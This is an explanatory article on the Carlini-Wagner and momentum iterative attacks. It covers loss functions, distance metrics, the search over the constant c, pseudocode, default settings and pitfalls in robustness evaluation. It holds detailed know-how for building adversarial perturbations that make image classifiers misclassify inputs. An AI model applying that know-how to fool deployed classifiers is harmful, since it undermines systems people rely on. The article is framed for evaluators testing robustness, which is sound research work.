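# Carlini-Wagner and momentum iterative attacks: computing adversarial examples and testing robustness with them

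## What an evaluator needs to know before running either attack

The Carlini-Wagner and momentum iterative attacks compute adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Both use the classifier's gradients to decide what to change. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error, while the momentum iterative attack searches for the most damaging change within a fixed limit. People who build or audit image classifiers run these attacks to measure robustness.

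Carlini and Wagner (2016), at the University of California, Berkeley, presented their attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and used it to break defensive distillation, a retraining defence that had stopped earlier attacks. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), at Tsinghua University and Intel Labs China, presented the momentum iterative attack in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. It won both attack contests in a competition at the NIPS 2017 machine learning conference. Both groups wrote that they hoped their attacks would serve as a benchmark for later defences.

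An evaluator wants to know how small a change makes the classifier err, and random noise is a poor way to find out. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which coined the term "adversarial examples", perturbed handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Computed perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues for worst-case testing because random trials can miss rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing a failure, but a search that aims for the failure can find it.

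### The classifier and its input gradient

An image enters the network as a list x of n numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An MNIST digit has 784 of them. An image for Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs from the ImageNet dataset, has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203. The network computes one score per class, the logits Z(x), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

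F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

The predicted label C(x) is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class y:

J(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

For example, a model might assign logits of 5, 3 and 1 to three classes, the first of which is correct. The probabilities are then 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and J is 0.14. If a small change to the image moves the logits to 3.9, 4.1 and 1, the second class has probability 0.54 and the first has 0.44, so the model misclassifies the image, and J rises to 0.82.

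Training computes the gradient of the loss J with respect to the weights and changes the weights to lower the loss. An attack instead keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the image, written ∇ₓJ. Each of this gradient's n entries is the rate at which the loss changes as one input value increases. One forward and one backward pass through the network give all n entries. Estimating them by slightly changing one input value at a time would take more than a quarter of a million runs of Inception v3 for a single image.

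### Measuring the size of a change

The perturbation δ is the change added to the input x, so the attacked image is x + δ. Three distances are commonly used to measure the size of δ. The L0 distance is the number of changed pixels, the L2 distance is the Euclidean length of δ, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value.

For a four-pixel greyscale image, the perturbation (0, 0.06, −0.08, 0) has an L0 distance of 2, an L2 distance of 0.10 and an L∞ distance of 0.08. The perturbation (0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) has distances of 4, 0.10 and 0.05. They are the same size under L2, but the first is smaller under L0 and the second is smaller under L∞. An attack built for one distance can therefore produce perturbations that look unnecessarily large under another.

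The numbers also depend on the pixel scale and the image size, so a robustness figure can't be interpreted without its distance metric and pixel scale. Dong and colleagues allow an L∞ change of 16 on the 0–255 scale, which is 0.063 on the unit scale. If each of an image's n values changes by ε, the L2 distance is ε√n, so under this limit the L2 distance can reach 32.5 at Inception v3's resolution. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average L2 distance of only 0.96 to make the same network assign images to a randomly chosen wrong class.

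None of the three distances matches human perception well, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best. A real attacker may not care about any of them. Someone disguising malware, for example, needs the program to keep working, but can change any number of bytes. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues concede that limits on these distances represent real threats poorly. They still defend using them, because a model that fails against small L∞ changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too, even though resisting those changes doesn't show that it would resist such an attacker.

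### What the attacker wants and can see

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one chosen wrong class t, so it usually needs a larger change. The difference matters most when there are many similar classes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, point out that an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. They therefore also targeted the class to which the model gave the lowest probability, for instance turning a dog into an aeroplane. Carlini and Wagner ran only targeted attacks and reported results for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one. Running the attack against every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input gives a slow but accurate untargeted attack.

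A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients. Granting the attacker this much access follows Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that designers should assume the enemy knows the system. It is also the safe assumption for an evaluator. A model that resists every white-box attack also resists attackers who know less, but resisting those attackers does not guarantee that it resists white-box attacks.

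An attacker without access can still use a transfer attack, which means computing adversarial examples on one model, the source model, and trying them on another, the target model. When Szegedy and colleagues tested this on small MNIST networks, examples computed on one network caused a 20.3% error rate on a second, smaller one, while larger Gaussian noise caused no errors.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

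*DeepFool* (2015), which introduced another gradient-based attack, defines a classifier's robustness at x as r(x), the distance from x to the nearest adversarial example. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.5, then r(x) is at most 0.5, and anyone can confirm this by running the model once on the attacked image. If the attack finds nothing, r(x) could still have any value. The search may have stopped too early or got stuck at a poor local optimum, or the model's gradients may have been useless, a condition known as gradient masking.

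Attacks give an upper bound on robustness. A lower bound requires a proof that no adversarial example exists within some distance, and such proofs are much harder to get. This is why Carlini, Athalye and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", meaning that a claim of robustness must hold against all attacks, including those nobody has written yet.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured how loose the upper bound is in practice on a network small enough to analyse exactly, with about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on ten MNIST digits, aiming each digit at all nine wrong classes. They then searched for the true minimum with Reluplex, a program that either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that there is none. In the 38 of 90 cases that Reluplex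 finished under L∞, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038.

The average gap of about 12% is reassuring, but in many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than what the attack had found. Gradient descent had settled in a local minimum, and taking random steps first did not help much. These results come from a tiny network, and exact verification is NP-complete, so the 12% can't be treated as a known error margin for a large model.

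### Two ways to pose the problem

An evaluator can require the model to make an error and minimise the distance from the original input, which is called a minimum-norm attack, or limit that distance to a budget ε and maximise the loss, which is called a fixed-budget attack.

| | Minimum-norm attack | Fixed-budget attack |
|---|---|---|
| Find δ that | minimises ‖δ‖ | maximises J(x + δ, y) |
| Subject to | C(x + δ) = t (or ≠ y if untargeted) | ‖δ‖ ≤ ε |
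| And also | every value of x + δ stays in [0, 1] | every value of x + δ stays in [0, 1] |
| Result for one image | a distance | an error, or no error, at ε |
| Example | Carlini-Wagner | momentum iterative |

With a perfect solver, the choice between a minimum-norm and a fixed-budget attack would hardly matter. An adversarial example exists within ε exactly when r(x) ≤ ε, so an evaluator could find r(x) by binary search over budgets. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, uses a similar search to find the smallest budget at which a fixed-budget attack succeeds, which makes its results comparable with those of minimum-norm attacks. The search requires a new run for every budget. It can also miss the smallest successful budget, because an imperfect attack may succeed at a small budget and fail at a larger one, even though the perturbation it found earlier also fits within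 the larger budget.

A second gap between the two problems is that the fixed-budget attack maximises a loss, and a high loss does not always mean an error. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and the other two classes 0.35 and 0.25. Its answer is right, and the cross-entropy loss J is 0.92. If the probabilities are instead 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, its answer is wrong, even though J is only 0.80. With K classes, a cross-entropy below log 2 guarantees a correct answer, since the correct class then has more than half the probability, and one above log K guarantees an error. Between these values, the answer may be right or wrong. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that range runs from 0.69 to 6.9, so the choice of loss function can determine whether an attack succeeds.

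### Turning runs into scores

The attack success rate is the share of inputs on which the attack produces an error. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack at a stated budget. The two often have different denominators, so they need not add up to 100%. Dong and colleagues, for example, drew 1,000 images that all their models classified correctly before the attack. Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack at ε = 8/255 turns 608 of those into errors. The success rate on correctly classified images is 64%, while the robust accuracy is 342 out of 1,000, or 34.2%.

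The success rate of a minimum-norm attack carries little information. Carlini and Wagner count a success whenever the attack reaches the chosen class, however large the change, and their attacks always succeeded. Models differ in the distance, meaning the size of the change the attack finds, which is usually summarized by its median over the test images. An image the model already misclassifies has distance 0, and an image on which the attack fails has infinite distance. Five images with distances 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and "not found" have a median of 0.02. The same distances also give robust accuracy at any budget, in this case 60% at 0.01 and 40% at 0.03.

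An attack's mean distance can't include the images on which it failed, so weak attacks look better than they are. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison of loss functions, with the hardest wrong class on MNIST as the target, a loss they rejected had an average L2 distance of 2.93, while the one they kept averaged 6.03. But the rejected loss succeeded on only 18% of the images, presumably the easy ones, while the one they kept succeeded on all of them.

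A weaker attack gives a higher robust accuracy and a larger median distance, so any error in either score makes the model look more robust than it is. Comparing two models is even riskier, because the scores may overestimate their robustness by different amounts.

### The attacks that came before

**Box-constrained L-BFGS.** Szegedy and colleagues posed the minimum-norm problem in 2013 and found it too hard to solve directly. They replaced it with a weighted sum,

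minimise c·‖δ‖ + J(x + δ, t), with every value of x + δ in [0, 1]

and gave it to L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that can respect such limits on the values. The constant c sets the price of distance: a high price keeps δ small but may leave the label unchanged. The attack therefore solves the problem for many values of c and keeps the closest example that reaches class t. (The paper asks for the smallest c that works; with c in front of the distance, it should be the largest.) For a convex loss the procedure would be exact. Neural networks are not convex, so it gives an approximation. Carlini and Wagner kept the weighted sum and changed the loss, the optimiser and the way of keeping pixel values in range.

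**FGSM.** The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Every input value moves by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. It may seem odd to throw away the sizes of the entries, but under an L∞ limit this is the best possible step if the loss is locally linear. Write g for the gradient. Near x the loss is then

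J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

and the only restriction is that no |δᵢ| exceeds ε. The limit applies to each value separately, so spending on one value takes nothing from another. Each term gᵢδᵢ can reach ε|gᵢ| at most, and it does so at δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ). The total gain is ε·Σ|gᵢ|.

With g = (3, −0.5, 0.1) and ε = 0.1, the sign step raises the loss by 0.36. Scaling the gradient down to fit the limit raises it by only 0.31, because the second and third values barely change. An L2 limit applies to the combined size of the changes, so the best step is along the gradient, ε·g/‖g‖₂.

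The formula for the gain also shows why random noise changes the loss so little. If the n gradient entries have similar size m, the sign step raises the loss by about εmn. Random changes of ±ε mostly cancel and typically shift the loss by about εm√n. The ratio is √n, which is roughly 518 for an Inception v3 image.

The FGSM step is exactly optimal for logistic regression, which is linear up to its final sigmoid. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s and raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25. Deep networks are nonlinear, so the linear approximation fails over a large step. FGSM with ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale fooled Inception v3 on 72.3% of Dong and colleagues' images.

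**I-FGSM.** Kurakin and colleagues dealt with the curvature by taking many small steps and computing a new gradient at each:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

After each step of I-FGSM, the Clip function returns every value to within ε of the original and to the valid pixel range. "Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" sets the step size α to 1 on the 0–255 scale and takes the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which is 20 steps at ε = 16. That is enough to reach the edge of the budget without much extra computation. In tests by Dong and colleagues, FGSM had a 72.3% success rate, while ten-step I-FGSM reached 100% on the same images. Their momentum iterative attack uses the same loop but follows an accumulated gradient instead of only the latest one.

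**PGD.** Projected gradient descent, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, has nearly the same update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

Here Π projects the result back to the nearest permitted point. For L∞ this means clipping, as in I-FGSM, so the practical difference is that PGD usually begins at a random point within the budget, and the evaluator can repeat it from many such points. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images. The runs ended at different points but at very similar losses, with no outliers. This led them to conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better maxima, though they granted that isolated ones might exist.

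Exact verification has since shown how much PGD can miss. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) describes a verifier that, given enough time, returns for every test image either an adversarial example within ε or a proof that none exists. On an MNIST network trained to be robust, PGD found errors on 4.11% of the images at ε = 0.1, and the true figure was 4.38%. On networks of the same design trained for larger budgets, PGD found 22.70% against a true 25.79% at ε = 0.3, and 39.22% against 48.98% at ε = 0.4. In the last case, an evaluator relying on PGD would have reported a robust accuracy of about 61% when the real figure was 51%. PGD was far more likely to miss when an image's nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the budget, so the overestimate is likely to be worst for models with many such images.

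## Running the Carlini-Wagner attack for Euclidean distance

A minimum-norm attack has to meet the condition C(x + δ) = t, meaning that the model assigns the target class t. Gradient descent can't use this condition as it stands, because the label stays constant over whole regions and then jumps. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace it with a function f that is at most 0 exactly when the model predicts t, and add f to the quantity they minimise:

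minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), with every value of x + δ in [0, 1]

This is the weighted sum that Szegedy and colleagues used, except that c multiplies the loss instead of the distance, so a higher c favours misclassification over a small perturbation. For some value of c, the best solution to this problem is also the best solution to the original one. The attacker has to choose f, keep the pixel values valid and find c.

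### Seven candidate losses

Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of f. In the table, Fᵢ is the probability of class i, Zᵢ is its logit, and "max" means the largest value among classes other than t. The notation (e)⁺ means max(e, 0), and softplus(e) = log(1 + exp(e)) is a smooth version of it. The results are for 1,000 MNIST instances, with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target and the tanh change of variables described below.

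| Loss | Formula | Mean L2 distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | cross-entropy, −log Fₜ, plus a constant | 4.35 | 100% |
| f2 | (max Fᵢ − Fₜ)⁺ | 3.22 | 44% |
| f3 | softplus(max Fᵢ − Fₜ) − log 2 | 3.47 | 44% |
| f4 | (0.5 − Fₜ)⁺ | 4.03 | 55% |
| f5 | probably −log(2Fₜ) | 3.58 | 100% |
| f6 | (max Zᵢ − Zₜ)⁺ | 3.47 | 100% |
| f7 | softplus(max Zᵢ − Zₜ) − log 2 | 3.53 | 100% |

The mean distances for f2, f3 and f4 cover only successful attacks, so f2's mean of 3.22 doesn't show that it is better than f6, whose mean is 3.47. Among the losses that always succeeded, f6 gave the smallest mean distance, and Carlini and Wagner based their attack on it.

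Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so f2 and f6 are zero on exactly the same images. But f6 succeeded every time and f2 less than half the time, because their slopes differ. Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from each original image to its adversarial example and found that the logit Zₜ changes almost linearly along it, with a correlation above 0.9. The probability Fₜ therefore follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which is nearly flat at the original image.

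With only two classes, the slope of Fₜ with respect to the gap between the logits is Fₜ(1 − Fₜ). This is about 0.0000008 when the correct class leads by 14 logits and 0.25 at the decision boundary, about 300,000 times as large. The constant c therefore has to be very large for the search to start moving the image. But once the image has moved a little, the same c makes the distance term negligible, and the search takes whatever direction lowers f fastest. When Carlini and Wagner tried constants between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10¹⁰, the average constant for f4 was 10⁶.

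This gives evaluators a practical reason to check whether their model returns logits or probabilities. According to the instructions in *nn robust attacks* (Carlini, 2016), the code released with the paper, the prediction function should leave out the softmax. If an evaluator passes in probabilities by mistake, the attack still runs, but it minimises f2 instead of f6.

Two of the seven formulas appear to contain misprints. Carlini and Wagner print f1 as −loss + 1, where the loss is the cross-entropy for class t. That expression is at most 0 when Fₜ is below 0.37, so minimising it would push the image away from the target. The sign must be wrong. They print f5 as −log(2Fₜ − 2), but 2Fₜ − 2 is never positive, so the logarithm is undefined. *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) repeats both formulas unchanged. Nicholas Carlini has also turned the list into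 a test that asks language models to identify the incorrect equations.

The obvious correction to f5, −log(2Fₜ), equals the cross-entropy minus a constant, so it has the same gradient as the corrected f1. Yet the mean distances in the two rows are 3.58 and 4.35, so at least one row must come from a different formula or a different way of computing it. The advantage of f6 over cross-entropy is therefore uncertain, and could be as small as the gap between 3.47 and 3.58. The slopes of f2, f3 and f4 explain their much larger failures.

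### Why the cross-entropy gradient fades

Most fixed-budget attacks raise the cross-entropy of the correct class y. In terms of the logits, this loss is

J(x, y) = −Z_y + log Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ)

Differentiating with respect to each logit gives p_y − 1 for the correct class and pᵢ for every other class i, where p is the vector of probabilities. As *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) points out, this result depends only on the softmax and the loss, so it holds for any network architecture. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the image:

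∇ₓJ = (p_y − 1)·∇ₓZ_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ·∇ₓZᵢ

The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y, so the gradient is 1 − p_y times a difference between logit gradients. When the model assigns the correct class a probability close to 1, the gradient is therefore close to zero.

If a model outputs logits 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits are −0.13, 0.12 and 0.02. Multiplying all the model's logits by 100 leaves every predicted label unchanged but lowers the second class's probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores a zero and the gradient vanishes completely. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient entry, so they can handle very small entries but not entries that are exactly zero.

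*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes this failure in a published CIFAR-10 model, which sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. At the model's original logit scale, almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

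A targeted attack instead lowers the cross-entropy of the *target* class, J(x, t), so the common factor becomes 1 − pₜ. This is close to 1 at the original image because the model gives the target class a very low probability. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) analyses the gradient when the model gives a high probability to some class r other than the target. The exponential for class r then dominates the softmax sum, so the gradient is approximately ∇ₓZᵣ − ∇ₓZₜ, with no small factor shrinking it.

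Carlini and Wagner extend their explanation of f4's failure to f1, citing an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the adversarial example. These figures fit a loss built on Fₜ itself, but not −log Fₜ, whose gradient is large near the original image.

Targeted cross-entropy can still fail in practice if software computes the softmax before taking the logarithm, because Fₜ may round to zero in the first step. Carlini and Wagner found that L-BFGS stalled on defensively distilled networks because gradients rounded to zero, and that it worked again when they replaced its loss with their own.

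### The margin loss

The final attack uses f6 with one addition:

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The inner maximum is the largest logit among the other classes, and subtracting the target's logit from it gives how far the target is behind. With logits of 5, 3 and 1 and the second class as the target, f is 5 − 3 = 2. If the logits move to 3.9, 4.1 and 1, the difference is −0.2. The loss stops falling once the target leads by κ, the confidence parameter. At κ = 0, f is now 0 and has no gradient, while at κ = 1, f is −0.2 and the attack continues until the target leads by 1.

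While the target is behind, the gradient of f is ∇ₓZᵢ − ∇ₓZₜ for the strongest competitor i. It does not shrink as the model becomes more confident, because it contains no probabilities. Once the target leads by more than κ, the gradient of f is zero and only the distance term acts, pulling the image back towards the original. The search therefore stays near the point where the target leads by exactly κ. Cross-entropy has no cut-off. In a two-class model it still acts at half strength on the decision boundary, and Carlini and Wagner warn that it can lead gradient descent to very strong but very distant adversarial examples.

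For measuring distance, κ should be 0, the value Carlini and Wagner used. A higher value makes the perturbation longer, though it can help the example fool other models.

The untargeted loss swaps the two terms:

f(x′) = max( Z(x′)_y − max_{i≠y} Z(x′)ᵢ , −κ )

The untargeted version of the loss measures the lead of the correct class y over its strongest rival. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses this version with κ = 0, the Adam optimiser and a binary search for c. It needs only one run per image, but that run may move towards a rival class that is close at first but requires a large perturbation to reach.

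### Keeping pixel values valid

Unlike L-BFGS, most optimisers for neural networks can't keep pixel values between 0 and 1 by themselves, so Carlini and Wagner tested three ways to enforce these limits.

Projected gradient descent takes an ordinary step and then clips each value to the range. This can disrupt an optimiser that carries information between steps, because clipping moves the image without correcting that information. Clipped gradient descent leaves the variable unconstrained and puts the clipping inside the loss, replacing f(x + δ) with f(min(max(x + δ, 0), 1)). A value far outside the range then gets no gradient from f, so the search can get stuck even when bringing the value back would help.

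The method they adopted replaces the image with a new variable w:

x + δ = (tanh(w) + 1)/2

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid image, so any optimiser can change w freely. Carlini and Wagner describe this as a smoothed form of clipping that avoids the flat regions.

In Carlini and Wagner's results, the change of variables found adversarial examples at clearly smaller distances than clipping inside the loss, but not smaller than projection. With f6 and a random target class, the average distance was 3.47 for the change of variables, 3.41 for projection and 4.11 for clipping. Against the hardest target class, the averages were 6.03, 5.89 and 7.50. The change of variables is more convenient than projection because an evaluator can use a standard optimiser without modification.

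The convenience has a cost near black and white. Writing x′ for a pixel value of the attacked image, the derivative is

dx′/dw = (1 − tanh²(w))/2 = 2x′(1 − x′)

which is 0.5 at mid-grey, 0.18 at a pixel value of 0.9 and about 0.02 at 0.99. The chain rule multiplies the gradient by this factor, so the search gets a much weaker signal from a nearly white pixel than from a grey one, even if both matter equally to the classifier.

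When a pixel is exactly 0 or 1, the factor is zero and w is infinite. This matters for MNIST digits, whose backgrounds are mostly pure black. Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, avoids the infinity by shrinking the pixel range very slightly before converting it to w. A black pixel then starts at about w = −7.6, where the derivative is around 0.0000005, so plain gradient descent would barely move it.

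The same file stores pixel values between −0.5 and 0.5. If an evaluator supplies images scaled from 0 to 1, the conversion to w has no valid result for pixel values above about 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from every pixel beforehand fixes this without changing distances.

### The optimiser

Carlini and Wagner tried ordinary gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks. All three found solutions of the same quality, but Adam found them much faster. Adam keeps running averages of each gradient entry and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. So when the gradient for a value of w keeps the same sign, that value moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, whether the gradient is large or small.

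This makes up for much of the weak gradient near black and white. At a learning rate of 0.01, the black pixel above needs around 530 steps to reach a value of 0.01 if its gradient always points the same way. That is a small part of a 10,000-step run but more than half of a 1,000-step run. Adam also adds a small constant to its divisor, so it can't fully compensate when c is tiny and the gradient almost disappears.

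In 92% of cases, Adam came within 5% of the best result in its first 1,000 iterations. Carlini and Wagner ran all 10,000 anyway.

### The search for c

A linear model shows what c does. Suppose the target starts m logits behind, and moving a distance s in the best direction reduces the gap by gs, where g is the length of the gradient of the gap. The attack minimises

s² + c·max(m − gs, 0)

Until the target class has the highest score, increasing the distance s raises the squared-distance term at rate 2s and lowers the weighted loss term at rate cg. The search therefore stops at s = cg/2 unless it first reaches the decision boundary at s = m/g. It reaches the boundary only if c is at least 2m/g².

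With m = 4 and g = 2, the boundary is at distance 2, and c must be at least 2 for the attack to reach it. At c = 1, the attack stops halfway and fails, even though an adversarial example exists. At any c above 2, the best solution is still the boundary point, because the margin loss doesn't decrease beyond it. If a defender multiplies all the logits by 100, both m and g grow by the same factor, so the threshold for c falls to 0.02 while the boundary stays at distance 2. The attack can adjust to this change only if it searches over c instead of using a fixed value.

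With a large c, the first steps reduce the loss without regard to distance. Because real networks aren't linear, the search may then end in a poor local minimum. When Carlini and Wagner ran f6 on MNIST with values of c from 0.01 to 100, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. It always succeeded with c above 1, but the distances grew.

Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c at which the attack succeeds. The distance at this c is usually close to the best found at any c, within 5% in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%. To compare the seven losses, they ran 20 steps of binary search over c with 10,000 Adam iterations per step, or 200,000 iterations for each image and target.

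The released code uses nine search steps by default. It starts at c = 0.001 and multiplies c by ten after each failure until the attack succeeds. From then on, it tries the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked. If an image needs c to be at least 0.4, the search tries

0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 0.55, 0.325, 0.4375, 0.381, 0.409

and ends within about 2.5% of the threshold. If the attack never succeeds, the last value it tries is 100,000. A model with unusually small logits could need more than that. In that case the attack would fail because its search ended too early, and the failure would say nothing about the model's robustness.

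### Pseudocode and default settings

The following procedure attacks one image with pixel values between 0 and 1. It follows the structure of the released code and adds the rounding step described in the paper.

```
w_start = arctanh((2x - 1) * 0.9999995)
low = 0;  high = 10^10;  c = 0.001
best_image = none;  best_distance = infinity

repeat 9 times:
    w = w_start
    reset Adam
    found = false

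    repeat 10,000 times:
        x_new  = (tanh(w) + 1) / 2
        gap    = max(Z(x_new)[i] for i != t) - Z(x_new)[t]
        sqdist = sum((x_new - x)^2)

        if gap < -kappa:
            found = true
            if sqrt(sqdist) < best_distance:
                best_image    = x_new
                best_distance = sqrt(sqdist)

        objective = sqdist + c * max(gap, -kappa)
        w = Adam step on objective, learning rate 0.01

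    if found:  high = c
    else:      low  = c

    if high < 10^9:  c = (low + high) / 2
    else:            c = 10 * c

if best_image = none:  report failure
round best_image to whole pixel values
check its label, repair if necessary, recompute its distance
```

The procedure checks for success at every iteration and keeps the successful image closest to the original from the whole run, because the search hovers around the decision boundary and may end on an unsuccessful image. Each new value of c starts again from the original image with a newly initialized Adam optimizer, so a bad path taken at a high c does not affect the next attempt.

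| Setting | Default in the released code | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Search steps for c | 9 | More steps locate the smallest successful c more precisely |
| Iterations per step | 10,000 | Fewer iterations may stop before the search has converged |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | A lower rate is more accurate but slower |
| Initial c | 0.001 | Matters little if there are many search steps |
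| Confidence κ | 0 | A higher value gives longer perturbations |
| Mode | targeted | The untargeted mode uses the correct class as its label |

An early-stopping option ends the run for the current value of c if the objective has fallen by less than 0.01% over a tenth of the iterations. Copies of the file differ in whether this option is on, so an evaluator should set it explicitly. Stopping early saves time but may end a run that has only slowed down.

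When the attack fails on an image, Carlini's code returns an array of zeros, which is a uniform grey image on its pixel scale. An evaluator who measures the distance of every returned image will include this grey image in the average. In an untargeted test, the model may also give it a different label from the original image's, which would count the failed attack as a success.

The default settings use up to 90,000 forward and backward passes for one image and one target, or up to 810,000 to target all nine wrong classes of a ten-class model. By comparison, Dong and colleagues ran I-FGSM for ten steps. Carlini and Wagner report that no attack took longer than a few minutes per image, and that running hundreds of L2 attacks in parallel on a graphics processor sped them up 10 to 100 times.

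That much computation is manageable for a test on 1,000 images, but *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) points out that the attack is too slow for adversarial training, which needs new adversarial examples throughout. Some libraries use lighter default settings. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner*, for instance, defaults to five search steps of 1,000 iterations, about an eighteenth of the computation.

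### Restarts and rounding

The paper describes two further steps that the released L2 file leaves out. The first is meant to avoid poor local minima. After finding an adversarial example at distance r, the attacker picks random starting points within r of the original image and runs the descent again from each. Carlini and Wagner found that this shortened the perturbations by 12% on average. Random starts helped little on the tiny network in the exact-verification test. An evaluator can find out whether they help on a particular model by trying a few restarts on a sample of images and checking whether the median distance falls.

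The second step is to round the pixel values, because the attack treats them as continuous but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner multiply each value by 255 and round it to the nearest whole number. If the rounded image is no longer adversarial, they search nearby whole-number images, changing one pixel value at a time. That search never failed in their tests, and their reported success rates include the rounding.

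Rounding matters more when the attack spreads its changes more thinly. In Carlini and Wagner's results for a random target class on MNIST, the average L2 distance was 1.76. Spread evenly over 784 values, that would be a change of 16 grey levels per value, so rounding has little effect. The untargeted attack on Inception v3 averaged 0.32 over 268,203 values, or about 0.16 of a grey level each. If the changes were that even, rounding would return every value to its original level and erase the perturbation. Real perturbations are uneven, so part of the change survives. But with κ = 0 the example lies almost on the boundary, so losing the rest can still flip the label back.

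An evaluator who skips rounding measures robustness to inputs that an 8-bit image file can't store. That may be appropriate if the attacker can feed numbers directly into the model, but if the attacker has to supply an image file, the evaluator needs to round the image and then recompute its distance and label.

### How small the perturbations are

Carlini and Wagner compared their L2 attack with DeepFool, which moves the image towards the decision boundary and stops as soon as the label changes. DeepFool is untargeted, so it is fair to compare it with their attack on the easiest wrong class for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and with their untargeted attack for ImageNet. The table gives mean L2 distances on the 0–1 pixel scale.

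| Attack and target | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, any wrong class | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Carlini-Wagner, easiest class or untargeted | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Carlini-Wagner, random class | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Carlini-Wagner, hardest class (least likely on ImageNet) | 2.60 | 0.51 | 2.22 |

Both attacks succeeded on every image, so these means cover all the images. DeepFool's perturbations were about 1.6 times as long as the Carlini-Wagner attack's on MNIST, five times as long on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 times on ImageNet. An evaluator relying on DeepFool alone would have overestimated the robustness of all three models by very different amounts.

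DeepFool is faster than Carlini and Wagner's attack, and they used their own implementation of DeepFool in the comparison, so the ratios may not hold for other versions. The CIFAR-10 mean of 0.17 for the easiest class may also be too low, because the model was only 85% accurate. If the 15% of images it already misclassified counted as distance 0, the mean for the rest would be about 0.20. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner avoided this problem by using only images that Inception v3 classified correctly.

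Carlini and Wagner also compared their attack with box-constrained L-BFGS in separate runs with random targets. On CIFAR-10, their attack always succeeded, with an average Euclidean distance of 0.31, while L-BFGS succeeded on 83% of images, with an average of 3.13.

None of the perturbed CIFAR-10 images looked different from the originals. On MNIST, almost all the changes were invisible. One of the few visible changes was to a 7 perturbed so that the model classified it as a 6. Carlini and Wagner also perturbed an all-black image to make the MNIST model classify it as each digit in turn. None of the resulting images contained a digit that a person could recognise.

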